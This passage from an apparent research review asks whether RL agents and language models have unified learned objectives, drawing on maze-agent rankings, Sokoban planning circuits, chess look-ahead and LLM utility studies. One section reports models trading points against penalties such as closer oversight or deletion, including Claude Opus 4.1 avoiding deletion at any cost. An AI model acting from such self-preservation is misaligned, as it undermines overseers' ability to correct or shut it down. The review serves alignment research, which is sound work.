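The first term favours reaching the goal, and the second favours uncertainty, which keeps P below 1. At the maximum, the goal's value is 1/τ. Brown and Young's fit gives τ = 0.698, so training raises the goal's value toward 1.43, where the simulated agent reaches the goal 81% of the time. For a second stage, the simulation starts from the numbers left by the first stage and repeats the process with the new goal.

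A grid of numbers called the *saliency matrix* sets how quickly each feature gains value, and lets training on one feature raise or lower the value of another. Its 55 adjustable entries, τ and a starting value make 57 numbers in total, which are the same for all 298 agents. Fitting adjusts these numbers to bring the predicted choices as close as possible to the real ones.

This arithmetic explains the effects on the rankings. Suppose, for simplicity, that all values start at zero and that training on one feature never affects another. Each stage then subtracts the goal's current value from 1.43 and divides the result between the goal's colour and shape in proportion to their saliency. The fitted saliencies are about 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond.

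| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 0.81 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

After training on the red diamond, a red cross is already worth 0.81 because it is red. The second stage only has to add 0.63, of which the cross shape gets 0.41, less than half of what it gets when training starts from zero. The diamond shape keeps its value because the second goal doesn't include it. In the opposite order, the cross shape keeps its full 0.95.

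The match between the table and the agents' behaviour is weak evidence for the method, because the saliencies were fitted to these same agents. Its predictions for agents left out of the fit are stronger evidence. Brown and Young measure error with the KL divergence, which compares the predicted probabilities of the three outcomes (one object, the other or neither) with how often each happened. A perfect prediction has an error of 0.

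| Basis for the prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Last training goal only | 0.204 |
| All training goals, order ignored | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| One value per feature, fitted to each agent's choices | 0.125 |
| One value per object, fitted to each agent's choices | 0.092 |

The error of latent policy gradients barely rose, to 0.153, when a quarter of the training histories were held out at a time. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, the method predicted two-stage agents with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for assigning equal probabilities and 0.264 for using the last goal alone. The method therefore captures something about how training shapes preferences. Order effects are real, but they account for little of the variation, because ignoring the order of the stages hardly changes the error.

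The last two rows of the table bear more directly on how many objectives an agent has. Describing each agent with ten feature values gives 88% of the improvement over equal probabilities that comes from giving each of the 24 objects its own value. To claim that an agent has one objective, we need a description much shorter than a list of what the agent did, and ten numbers for 276 sets of choices meet that requirement.

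The fit isn't exact, though. The error is 0.092, but if one value per object were exactly right, the randomness of 100 episodes would leave an error of only about 0.01. Part of the difference could come from agents that hesitate between two attractive objects and reach neither, which the formula doesn't allow for. Another part could arise because an object's pull depends on what else is in the maze. The published averages don't show how much each contributes.

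### What a ranking leaves open

The agents' coherent choices are evidence against erratic behaviour outside training, and against each pair of objects triggering its own unrelated habit. Training didn't require this coherence. Brown and Young used one random seed per agent, one kind of network and only mazes, but 298 agents with varied training histories are enough to show that the pattern isn't limited to a few networks.

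An agent attracted to objects by feature detectors would also pass the test. Suppose one part of the mouse's network responds strongly to crosses and another responds weakly to red, and the mouse moves toward whichever response is stronger. Its choices would follow a ranking set by the strength of these responses, and new objects would be ranked by their features. The network would not need to represent reaching a cross as an outcome.

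Animal researchers have a standard test for this difference. They teach a rat to run through a maze for food, then make the food unattractive by pairing it with an injection that causes illness. According to *Place vs. Response Learning*, a review of maze experiments, a rat that keeps running is acting from habit, and one that stops was running for the food. The result can depend on how much training the animal had. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes rats that pressed a lever less for devalued food after moderate training but kept pressing after extensive training. The test is hard to apply to a network whose weights no longer change, because making it avoid crosses would require training it again.

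Another option is to change the environment so that moving toward the object no longer works. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put hungry chicks in a runway with a food cup that moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as far, so a chick could reach it only by walking away. The chicks chased the cup instead. They reached it in 22% of trials when their whole surroundings moved with the cup and in 35% when only the cup moved. Other chicks, for which the cup moved half as far as they did, reached it in 94% and 99% of trials, respectively. Every group reached a stationary cup at least 96% of the time, so the chicks were able to walk to food.

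A chick that wanted the food but never worked out the strange rule would have behaved the same way. This problem is worse for the maze agents, which have no memory and can't notice that an object is retreating. The shift therefore has to be visible in the picture, like the detour that would test the CoinRun agent. A tester could place a cross behind a long wall and a ring within easy reach. A reflex toward crosses should leave the agent stuck at the wall, while an agent that can make the detour and treats crosses as a destination should go around or, if the walk is too long, settle for the ring.

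Tests like these need checking on agents whose habits are already known. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) examined a test in which responding prevents the reward. The test did not detect habits that extended training should have produced. A scripted agent with a known reflex would serve as a control for the maze version.

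Even an agent that took every detour could rank objects differently in another kind of maze. This is the main gap in the evidence, because all the training and test mazes came from the same generator. Both training stages used the same mazes, so a drive learned in one stage could not become tied to a setting unique to that stage, and the tests included no other setting where the drive might have been absent.

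The scores also average over layouts. The mouse that Mini and colleagues studied went to the cheese in 71.4% of mazes. A score gap of about 0.9 between the cheese and the corner would fit that rate perfectly, even though the layout of the maze predicted much of the choice. Brown and Young's agents might depend on layout in the same way, and their scores would not show it.

We can look for this without more training by varying the distances to objects. If an agent will take up to 4 extra steps to reach a cross instead of a ring, and up to 3 to reach a ring instead of a diamond, a fixed trade-off implies that it will take up to about 7 to reach a cross instead of a diamond. If its drives strengthen as objects get closer, these limits needn't add up this way.

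Changing the kind of maze, with the change built into training, would best separate the two hypotheses. A tester could reward an agent for reaching blue diamonds in open mazes and red crosses in mazes with narrow corridors, mixing the two throughout training so that neither goal comes first. No training maze would contain both objects, so reward would not favour either way of generalizing. The tester would then fit scores to the agent's choices in open mazes and use them to predict its choices in narrow ones. If the agent has a unified objective, the scores should predict those choices about as well as they predict choices in held-out open mazes. If its drives are bound to context, it should choose diamonds over crosses in open mazes and crosses over diamonds in narrow ones, so the predictions should fail specifically on diamond-cross pairs. Training a second agent with the goals swapped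 would show whether the mazes or the objects caused the difference. Researchers have retrained language models in one context and tested them in others, but in the maze version the tester controls all of the agent's training.

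## Do agents trained without a planner learn to plan, and toward what?

An agent whose choices fit one ranking of the objects may treat them as destinations, or it may only be drawn to them. An agent that plans must represent a destination, at least until the plan ends. Researchers have found plans inside networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban, although no one built a planner into them. These agents therefore don't act purely on reflex, but the plans are much weaker evidence about whether an agent would plan toward the same thing in every context.

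### Sokoban without a planner

A *model-based* agent has a model that predicts what each action will do, and usually a planning algorithm that uses the model to try out sequences of actions. *Model-free* training, which also produced the CoinRun and maze agents, gives the agent neither.

In Sokoban, the agent has to push four boxes onto four target squares inside a walled 8-by-8 area. It can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The agent earns 1 point for each box it puts on a target, loses 1 for each box it takes off, and earns 10 for finishing the level. It also gets a small penalty for every step.

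Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from each step to the next, on this puzzle. The memory of their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (*DRC*), consists of grids with one cell for every square of the puzzle. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers and runs all of them three times before each move, with each run called a *tick*. After a billion training steps, this version solved 99% of levels it had never seen, while three networks whose design mirrors a planning algorithm solved between 56% and 84%.

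Guez and colleagues forced the trained agent to stand still for up to 10 steps at the start of harder levels. It solved about 5% more of them, while a simpler recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory didn't improve. An agent with only fixed reflexes would gain nothing from seeing the same picture again, so the trained agent was probably computing something useful while it waited, though not necessarily a plan.

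### Reading the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a DRC agent. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They guessed that the agent would represent two things about each square: the direction from which it will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never.

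To check, they trained *probes*, which are small classifiers that read a chosen piece of information from a network's activations. For a given square, the probe computes a score for each value k:

score_k = w_k · g

Here g is the list of 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, and w_k is a list of 32 weights that the probe learns. The probe's answer is the value with the highest score. A probe has only 160 weights, far too few to solve the puzzle itself. Probes that read the agent's memory did far better than similar probes that read the puzzle directly, so most of the information must come from the agent's computation.

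Arrows drawn from the probes' predictions tend to join into routes from boxes to particular targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes form from tick to tick, some growing forward from a box and others backward from a target, with several growing at once. In one level, the agent started with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target a box would go to. The researchers conclude that the process strongly resembles *parallel bidirectional search*, in which a planner extends several routes at once, working from both the start and the goal. This part of the evidence comes from examples they selected and inspected.

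When the agent had to wait for 5 steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the probes became better at predicting what it would later do. Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network after every million training steps for the first 50 million. The copies whose plans the probes could read well also gained most from waiting.

### Making the agent follow a different plan

A probe can read information that the network never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the plan and checked whether the agent's behaviour changed with it. They built levels with a short and a long way to do the same thing, where the agent normally takes the short one. Then they added the probe's weights for "never" to the agent's memory at squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route:

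g′ = g + w_k

The intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. In 200 levels the agent itself had to take a long walk, and in another 200 it had to push a box the long way round. The control interventions used random weights of similar size.

| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
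|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between sets. But the probe weights did better in every comparison, usually by a wide margin, so the probed information helps control what the agent does.

All of these interventions changed the agent's route but not its destination. An agent that pushes the last box by a longer route is still pushing it onto a target. The experiment shows that the agent acts on its plans, but not what would happen if a plan led to a different destination. In the maze network, by contrast, editing one channel changed the mouse's destination.

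### How the network builds a plan

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) analysed a similar network of 1.29 million parameters on standard hard levels. Their probe predicted more than 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. When they edited the network to change the direction of a box, the agent moved the box in the new direction in 49.3% of cases. The edits seemed to fail when the new direction led to an obvious dead end. At least one of the three alternative directions worked in 82.5% of cases.

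They also built a probe for the target the agent would fill next. It predicted poorly, and edits based on it worked in at most 13.2% of cases. This is the closest either team came to intervening on the destination. The probe may have been a bad one, or the network may store no separate choice of target, and the choice emerges as routes connect.

When the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the agent, it usually formed a better one and followed it. This is better evidence of goal-directedness than success on ordinary levels, because a fixed sequence of habits could not recover from the bad plan. Bush and colleagues also give examples of the agent planning in levels where walls appear and disappear. The CoinRun agent was never tested in a comparable way.

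The agent also sometimes walked in a small circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Its plans were worse than usual when a circle began and improved faster while it walked. Forcing it to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent learned in training to give itself more time to plan.

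The agent can be short-sighted when it has too little time to plan. In levels that it solved only after waiting six steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait. This mistake could come from a local goal of filling the nearest target, or from valuing the whole level but having planned only the first part of it. Incomplete planning is the better explanation, because extra time fixed the mistake without any change to the reward.

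A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the plan forms. The network's memory has 96 channels, and 59 of them hold pieces of the plan. For example, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box there will go right. Deleting what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To match that number, they also tested 37 random plan channels, which cut the share by 41.3%.

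The weights between these channels extend a route one square at a time:

1. Squares next to boxes and targets light up in the channel for a possible move.
2. Weights that the team calls *plan extension kernels* copy the activity to the next square along, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Walls add negative activity, which travels back along the route and erases it.
3. If two routes would send the same box in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the other.

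In a level with two equally good routes, the researchers removed the connections that let one route suppress the other, and both routes stayed active. They found the same kinds of weights in four more networks trained from different random seeds.

In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), Sokoban agents with memory did best with 2 to 4 layers, while agents without it benefited from more. One plausible reason is that an agent with memory can spread its planning over several steps, so it needs to plan less before each move. The paper compares only reward, so it doesn't show where the planning happened.

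### Does the Sokoban agent have a learned objective?

Taufeeque and colleagues claim in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that this Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that runs its own search. The network does compare competing routes, and activity that starts at the targets helps determine which ones it keeps.

The evidence from the team's two papers is mixed, though. In 2024, they found no sign that the network assigned a value to each plan, and they concluded with low confidence that it didn't search by generating several plans and picking the best. In 2025, they did find competition between routes, but the strength of a route doesn't measure how much reward it would bring. The agent loses 0.1 points per step in their version of the game, yet the activations don't reflect the length of a route. The network prefers short routes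 because they connect box and target in fewer ticks and so win the competition. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

So the network has something like a search, but its objective is cruder than the reward. It is roughly to connect boxes to targets, taking whichever connection forms first. The researchers call this difference from the reward benign, which it is in ordinary levels. The result also shows what reading a planner can add to observing behaviour, since anyone who only watched the agent choose short routes would have wrongly guessed that it put a cost on steps.

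"Mesa-optimizer" is a reasonable label for this network, if a loose one. It doesn't settle whether the objective is unified.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Sokoban agents are small research networks, whereas Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess engine whose policy network has 109 million parameters. The engine normally combines this network with a tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search, so it picked a move after processing the position once. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't.

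The researchers found several signs that the network represents future moves. One came from *activation patching*, in which they replaced the activations at one square with those from a slightly altered position. This is similar to the resampling that Mini and colleagues used. Patching the square where the player's *next* move would land, after the opponent's reply, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average in layer 10, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55.

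They also found a component that passes information from the square of that later move to that of the first move. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of that type, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. They then trained a probe that identified the later move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

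Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose hard positions and didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, but that its look-ahead varies a lot with the position. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke the network's computation into simpler parts and also report parallel reasoning.

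Leela is a weaker example than Sokoban of planning without a planner. Its network learned to imitate the moves a tree search chose, so a planner produced its training data even though none runs inside the tested network.

The chess network also shows that a plan needn't control behaviour. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the network's preferred move after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an earlier layer but not at the final one. Signs of look-ahead were still present in these positions. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

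Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play takes over in the late layers. When they adjusted the activations near the end of the network to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 it had previously failed, but it also failed 129 it had previously solved.

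Leela's look-ahead finds the winning line, but its final move also depends on caution. The caution could have a fixed weight in every position, or it could be a context-bound heuristic triggered only by certain kinds of position. The steering experiment can't distinguish these, because it lowered the weight in every position at once. Training wouldn't have favored caution in these positions, though. When Sandmann and colleagues gave them to the search that produces Leela's training data, it put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move on average. Leela seems to apply a rule that usually works in chess even in positions where it loses.

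### Planning made of local rules

The arithmetic that Nikankin and colleagues studied in language models is the clearest example of computation by many narrow rules. A single neuron can implement more than one rule. For example, they classed one neuron under both a rule for results from 4 to 6 and a rule for results matching the pattern 005.

Networks trained on the board game Othello are harder to classify. Jenner and colleagues note that networks trained on lists of Othello moves can learn to keep track of the board. A network could do this with one general procedure for flipping discs or with many local rules, each covering one square and one arrangement of its neighbours, and either would give the correct board. Tracking the board also doesn't require aiming for an outcome, so we would learn nothing about goals from finding either method.

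Planning can be built from local rules, so plans can't simply be treated as evidence for a unified objective and rules as evidence for context-bound heuristics. In the Sokoban network, the plan extension kernels are local rules. Each one takes a 3-by-3 patch and applies a rule like "if the square to the left is on a route going right, continue the route here". Applied repeatedly across the grid, these rules add up to a search that works from both ends.

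A failure of the rules can also look like a missing goal. The network learned on 10-by-10 grids and had trouble keeping much longer routes stable. In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the strength of the kernels by 1.4, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 level. An observer who had seen only the unmodified network might have concluded that its goal didn't include distant boxes, when its problem was keeping the longer routes stable.

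### From planning to objectives

Planning is some evidence that an agent has a unified objective. A network that plans represents some end state and chooses its actions to bring it about. This rules out the extreme version of the context-bound hypothesis, in which the agent has only reflexes.

The inference from planning to a single learned objective is weaker, because a plan's end state can be local. Each route in the Sokoban network links one box to one target, and the network can store routes for different boxes without making them compete. In language models, the target can be as small as a word, as when a model settles on a rhyme before it writes the line. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports a planning circuit in open language models like the one an earlier team found in a proprietary model, and other researchers have reproduced the effect with rhymes. *A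 Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a decoder trained to read navigation plans from a language model's activations. A model can make either kind of plan without having a goal that lasts beyond the line or the maze.

The same planning machinery can also serve many goals. The plan extension kernels continue any route they receive. In Sokoban, routes begin at boxes and targets because the weights that process the image put activity there. If training had also made those weights start routes at another kind of square when the walls were arranged a certain way, the kernels would probably extend those routes too. The agent would then have a general planner but context-bound goals.

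One reply is that a planner needs a common scale for choosing between conflicting options. The Sokoban network chooses between conflicting routes by comparing how strongly each is active. An agent that compares all its aims on one scale nearly has a fixed trade-off among them. This is the best argument for expecting planners to have unified aims. It carries some weight for aims that compete in the same situation, but it doesn't apply to aims that never do. If one aim operates only in open levels and another only in narrow ones, no plan has to weigh them against each other, and nothing in training pushes them to agree.

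A made-up calculation shows how much the discovery of planning should count. Suppose that half of all networks plan, and that experiments like these find planning in 90% of networks that plan and in 10% of those that don't. If planners are no more likely than other networks to have a unified objective, finding a plan leaves the probability of a unified objective where it was. If two-thirds of planners have one and only one-third of non-planners do, the probability rises from 50% to

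0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 63%

Evidence that an agent plans makes it more likely to have a single learned objective only if we assume that planning tends to come with one. Hubinger and colleagues made a similar assumption when they expected models that search to have a coherent objective. None of the experiments on Sokoban or chess tests that link.

### What the agent might be planning toward

In ordinary Sokoban, several goals lead to the same behavior as "push boxes onto targets". Every training level has as many boxes as targets, so an agent whose goal is to fill every target behaves like one whose goal is to get every box onto a target. In the 2024 study, each type of square has its own colour and targets are pink, so an agent whose goal is to put boxes on pink squares would also behave the same way.

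Researchers have tested Sokoban agents well outside their training levels. Guez and colleagues raised the number of boxes from four to seven, and their best agent's success fell by only 3.5%. After its output layers were replaced, the network in the 2024 study solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training grids in both dimensions. Bush and colleagues found plans in levels with extra boxes and targets, and even in levels without the agent. But in all of these levels, boxes still belonged on the target squares. The tests therefore show whether planning still works in unfamiliar levels, which is consistent with both hypotheses.

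The missing experiment would put the target the agent learned to pursue somewhere it never appeared in training, and check whether the agent's plans and behaviour shift together. For example, researchers could train a DRC agent on levels where the targets are always in the right half of the grid, then test it on levels where they are in the left half. They would read the agent's plans before it moves and record where the boxes go.

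| Where the plans end | Where the boxes go | What would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Targets on the left | Targets on the left | A goal of filling target squares |
| Right half | Right half | A proxy tied to the region |
| Left in some kinds of level, right in others | The same places as the plans | A fixed trade-off or context-bound goals |
| Targets on the left | Right half | A habit that overrides the plan, as in chess |
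| Nowhere, because routes don't connect | No clear pattern | A loss of capability |

If a box gets stuck halfway, its position doesn't show whether the agent was aiming for the target and failed or was aiming for somewhere else. Reading the agent's plan would help, because a plan that ends at the target would suggest that it was aiming there and failed. The probes that read the plan have to be trained on the original levels. Bush and colleagues define a probe's correct answer by what the agent later does, so a probe retrained on the new levels would learn to match the new behaviour, and agreement between plan and behaviour would be weak evidence of what the agent was aiming for. Repeating the route interventions in the new levels would show whether the original probes still work there.

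One shift of this kind could identify a proxy, but it couldn't show that the agent has only one. After the first test, the researchers should write down a goal with fixed weights, such as 3 for a target square and 1 for the right half, and use it to predict the endpoints in levels that differ in other ways. These might have narrow corridors, more targets than boxes, or targets at various distances. If the agent has a unified objective, the same weights should stay accurate across these levels. The rival prediction, that the agent has context-bound heuristics, should name a context in advance, for instance that plans end at targets in open levels and in the right half when corridors are narrow.

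A version without new training is also possible. Eight of the 96 channels that Taufeeque and colleagues catalogued in 2025 mainly mark where objects are, mostly targets. Researchers could write a false target into these channels at an empty square. If the account of the kernels is right, routes should grow backward from that square, and the agent should push a box there. Repeating this in many kinds of level would show whether the planner plans toward any target it receives, or whether some settings change what it treats as a target.

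## Can one utility function explain a language model's choices?

Researchers can offer a language model a far wider range of outcomes than a maze agent, because they only have to describe the outcomes and ask which one it prefers. Preferences inferred from its answers are called *elicited preferences*. If they come from a unified objective, one utility function should reproduce them, as with the maze agents' choices.

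### From answers to utilities

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Their prompt presents two outcomes as options A and B, asks which state of the world the model would prefer, and tells it to answer with a single letter. They gave the model each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often it chose each outcome.

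To turn these shares into utilities, they used a *Thurstonian model*, which lets the utility of an outcome vary from one answer to the next. Each outcome has a mean utility μ and a variance σ², and its utility on any one occasion comes from a bell curve with that mean and variance. The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a gap of any size into a probability. If the means are equal, the chance is 50%. If they differ by 1 and both variances are 1, it is 76%, and if they differ by 3, it is 98%. Raising both variances to 4 brings the 76% down to 64%. The formula works much like the scores fitted to the maze agents, except that each outcome also has its own amount of noise.

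The fit uses two numbers for each of 500 outcomes, or 1,000 in all, and by default Mazeika and colleagues asked about roughly 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs. That is far more numbers than the ten feature values that predicted most of a maze agent's choices. The fit can still fail, because it has to predict choices on pairs left out of the fitting. But every outcome in those pairs already has a fitted utility, so a good score doesn't show that the fit would predict choices involving a new outcome.

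### Coherence that rises with scale

Across 23 language models, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better for more capable models. The correlation between this accuracy and a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.76. For GPT-4o, the utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0% of held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for simulated answers chosen at random. In the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples were preference cycles, compared with the 25% expected if a coin flip decided each preference.

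Mazeika and colleagues also offered the models lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

These results could have counted against a unified objective but didn't. The increase in coherence with scale is harder to interpret, because a small model that misreads the outcomes or answers almost at random will look incoherent whatever its goals are. Part of the increase probably reflects larger models reading the outcomes more accurately.

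### Strengthening an outcome step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, replied that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that the harder test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, three weaker than the original and three stronger. A hypothetical ladder might run from a government that jails its critics to one that protects their right to publish. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people checked them, and GPT-5.5 judged whether each step was a real improvement on the last, which left 100 of the 146 ladders.

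The researchers then had each model choose between every step and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. A model should choose step 5 over a given statement at least as often as it chooses step 4 over that statement. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives a curve of seven win rates, which passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. Each model produced 3,000 curves.

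| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | Curves that never fall, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The average over all 16 configurations was 59.5%. The models picked the stronger of two steps from the same ladder 97.3% of the time on average, so they understood the ladders. A model can therefore prefer step 5 to step 4, step 4 to an outside statement, and that statement to step 5, which is a cycle.

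These results also challenge the claim about scale. GPT-5.4-Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 60.0% without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

"Never falls" is an odd measure of coherence because it can pass a flat curve and fail one that rises almost steadily. A model that always chooses the outside statement, whatever the step, passes every time. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate with reasoning, but its average curve was notably flat, and only 58.0% of its curves showed a significant upward trend, compared with 77.2% for the average configuration. A version of GLM-4.5 without chat training passed on only 10.1% of curves, even though a steadily rising curve fitted its win rates very closely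 (R² = 0.964). The researchers scored this version from its exact probabilities, so it probably failed because of tiny dips that a count of 20 answers would hide.

The differences between topics may matter more. With reasoning on, curves about life and species passed 89% of the time, while those about personal freedom passed 39% of the time. Noise that was the same across topics would not produce this gap. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements about religion and freedom in their training text. The gap could also come from separate drives for separate topics, or from a single ranking in which the options on contested subjects lie close together.

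### Giving up points to avoid a penalty

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested whether models would give up points to avoid a penalty or gain a reward. They told a model to maximize its points by picking 1, 2 or 3, with each number earning that many points. Picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as less computing power, closer human oversight or deletion, at a strength from 0 to 10. One version instead offered free time for picking 2. They ran each of the six scenarios 50 times at each strength on eight models, giving 48 combinations of model and scenario.

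A model that weighs the penalty against the points should pick 3 when the penalty is mild and stop picking it once the penalty is strong enough. Penalty strength had a statistically significant effect on the choice in 23 combinations. But only 5 met the standard for meaningful coherence, which required a medium or large effect and a change that always went in the same direction. Another 17 counted as weak, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off.

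The standard is strict enough that a model making a smooth trade-off can fail it. GPT-4o's choices under capability restrictions varied by 90 percentage points across strengths, but they counted as weak because they didn't move steadily in one direction. With 50 answers per strength, chance alone often causes a small reversal. If a model's probability of picking 3 fell evenly from 100% at strength 0 to 0% at strength 10, its observed choices would still include at least one rise more than half the time, and it would then count as weak.

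The 26 combinations without a trade-off aren't good evidence of incoherence either. The prompt told the model to maximize points, so a model that always picks 3 is following instructions. It may give more weight to the instruction than to the penalty, or it may not treat the penalty as real. Claude Opus 4.1 ignored every penalty except deletion, which it avoided at any strength above 0. Mikaelson and colleagues interpret this as a trigger specific to certain threats, but a fixed objective with a very large weight on avoiding deletion and almost none on avoiding the other penalties would produce the same choices.

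A tester could tell these apart by making the model choose between the penalties. Suppose a model gives up a point to avoid losing half its computing power but accepts a moderate restriction on its capabilities to keep that point. If it weighs points and penalties the same way in every choice, it should choose the restriction when it has to accept one of the two penalties. The experiment only had the model trade each penalty against points, so it couldn't test this.

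### Choices between investments

One kind of choice does seem to follow a very short utility function. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave 12 models pairs of portfolios, each described by its expected return μ and standard deviation σ, which measures risk. They summarized each model's choices with the utility

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a larger β means a stronger aversion to risk. For example, suppose one portfolio returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%, and another returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%. At β = 0.004, the first is worth about 7.8 and the second 4.5, so the model takes the riskier one. At β = 0.011, they are worth about 0.5 and 3.6, so it takes the safer one. The estimates for the 12 models ran from about 0.003 to 0.011. In the seven models whose internal scores the researchers could read, β and one scale factor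 explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in how strongly the model favoured one portfolio over the other.

They also measured how well the choices met six conditions from economic theory, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Condition | A perfect score requires | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Always answering with one of the offered labels | 0.758–1.000 |
| Monotonicity | Preferring a portfolio with higher return and lower risk | 1.000 |
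| Continuity | Passing through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | No cycles among three portfolios | 0.857–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Choosing equally between two identical portfolios | 0.000–0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeping the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third appears | 0.122–0.920 |

The models ranked portfolios sensibly, but the strength of their preferences depended on how the portfolios were presented. When both portfolios were identical, many models chose the same label almost every time. Gemma 4 had the lowest independence score, 0.122, which corresponds to about a fifteenfold change in the odds of choosing one of the original two portfolios over the other.

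A model with a unified objective defined over returns and risks shouldn't change its choices because of a label or an option it would never choose. But the scores for reflexivity and independence are also lower for models with strong preferences, because the same relative variation in those preferences changes the odds more. Excluding Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the three models with the smallest scale factors had the three highest scores for independence. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable, and that the instability appears only when a model is nearly indifferent between options.

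### Judgments on a user's behalf

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models two kinds of questions about flights, apartments and hotels. An item question asks for the most a described user would pay for something. An offer question gives two items with their prices and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

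If one utility function explains a model's choices, its answers to related questions should agree. Suppose the model estimates that a user would pay up to $400 for one flight and $500 for another, and the flights cost $350 and $400. The second flight leaves the user $50 better off, so the model should estimate that the second flight's price could rise by $50 before the two were equally good. If it answered $90, no single set of dollar values would fit both the valuations and the price increase.

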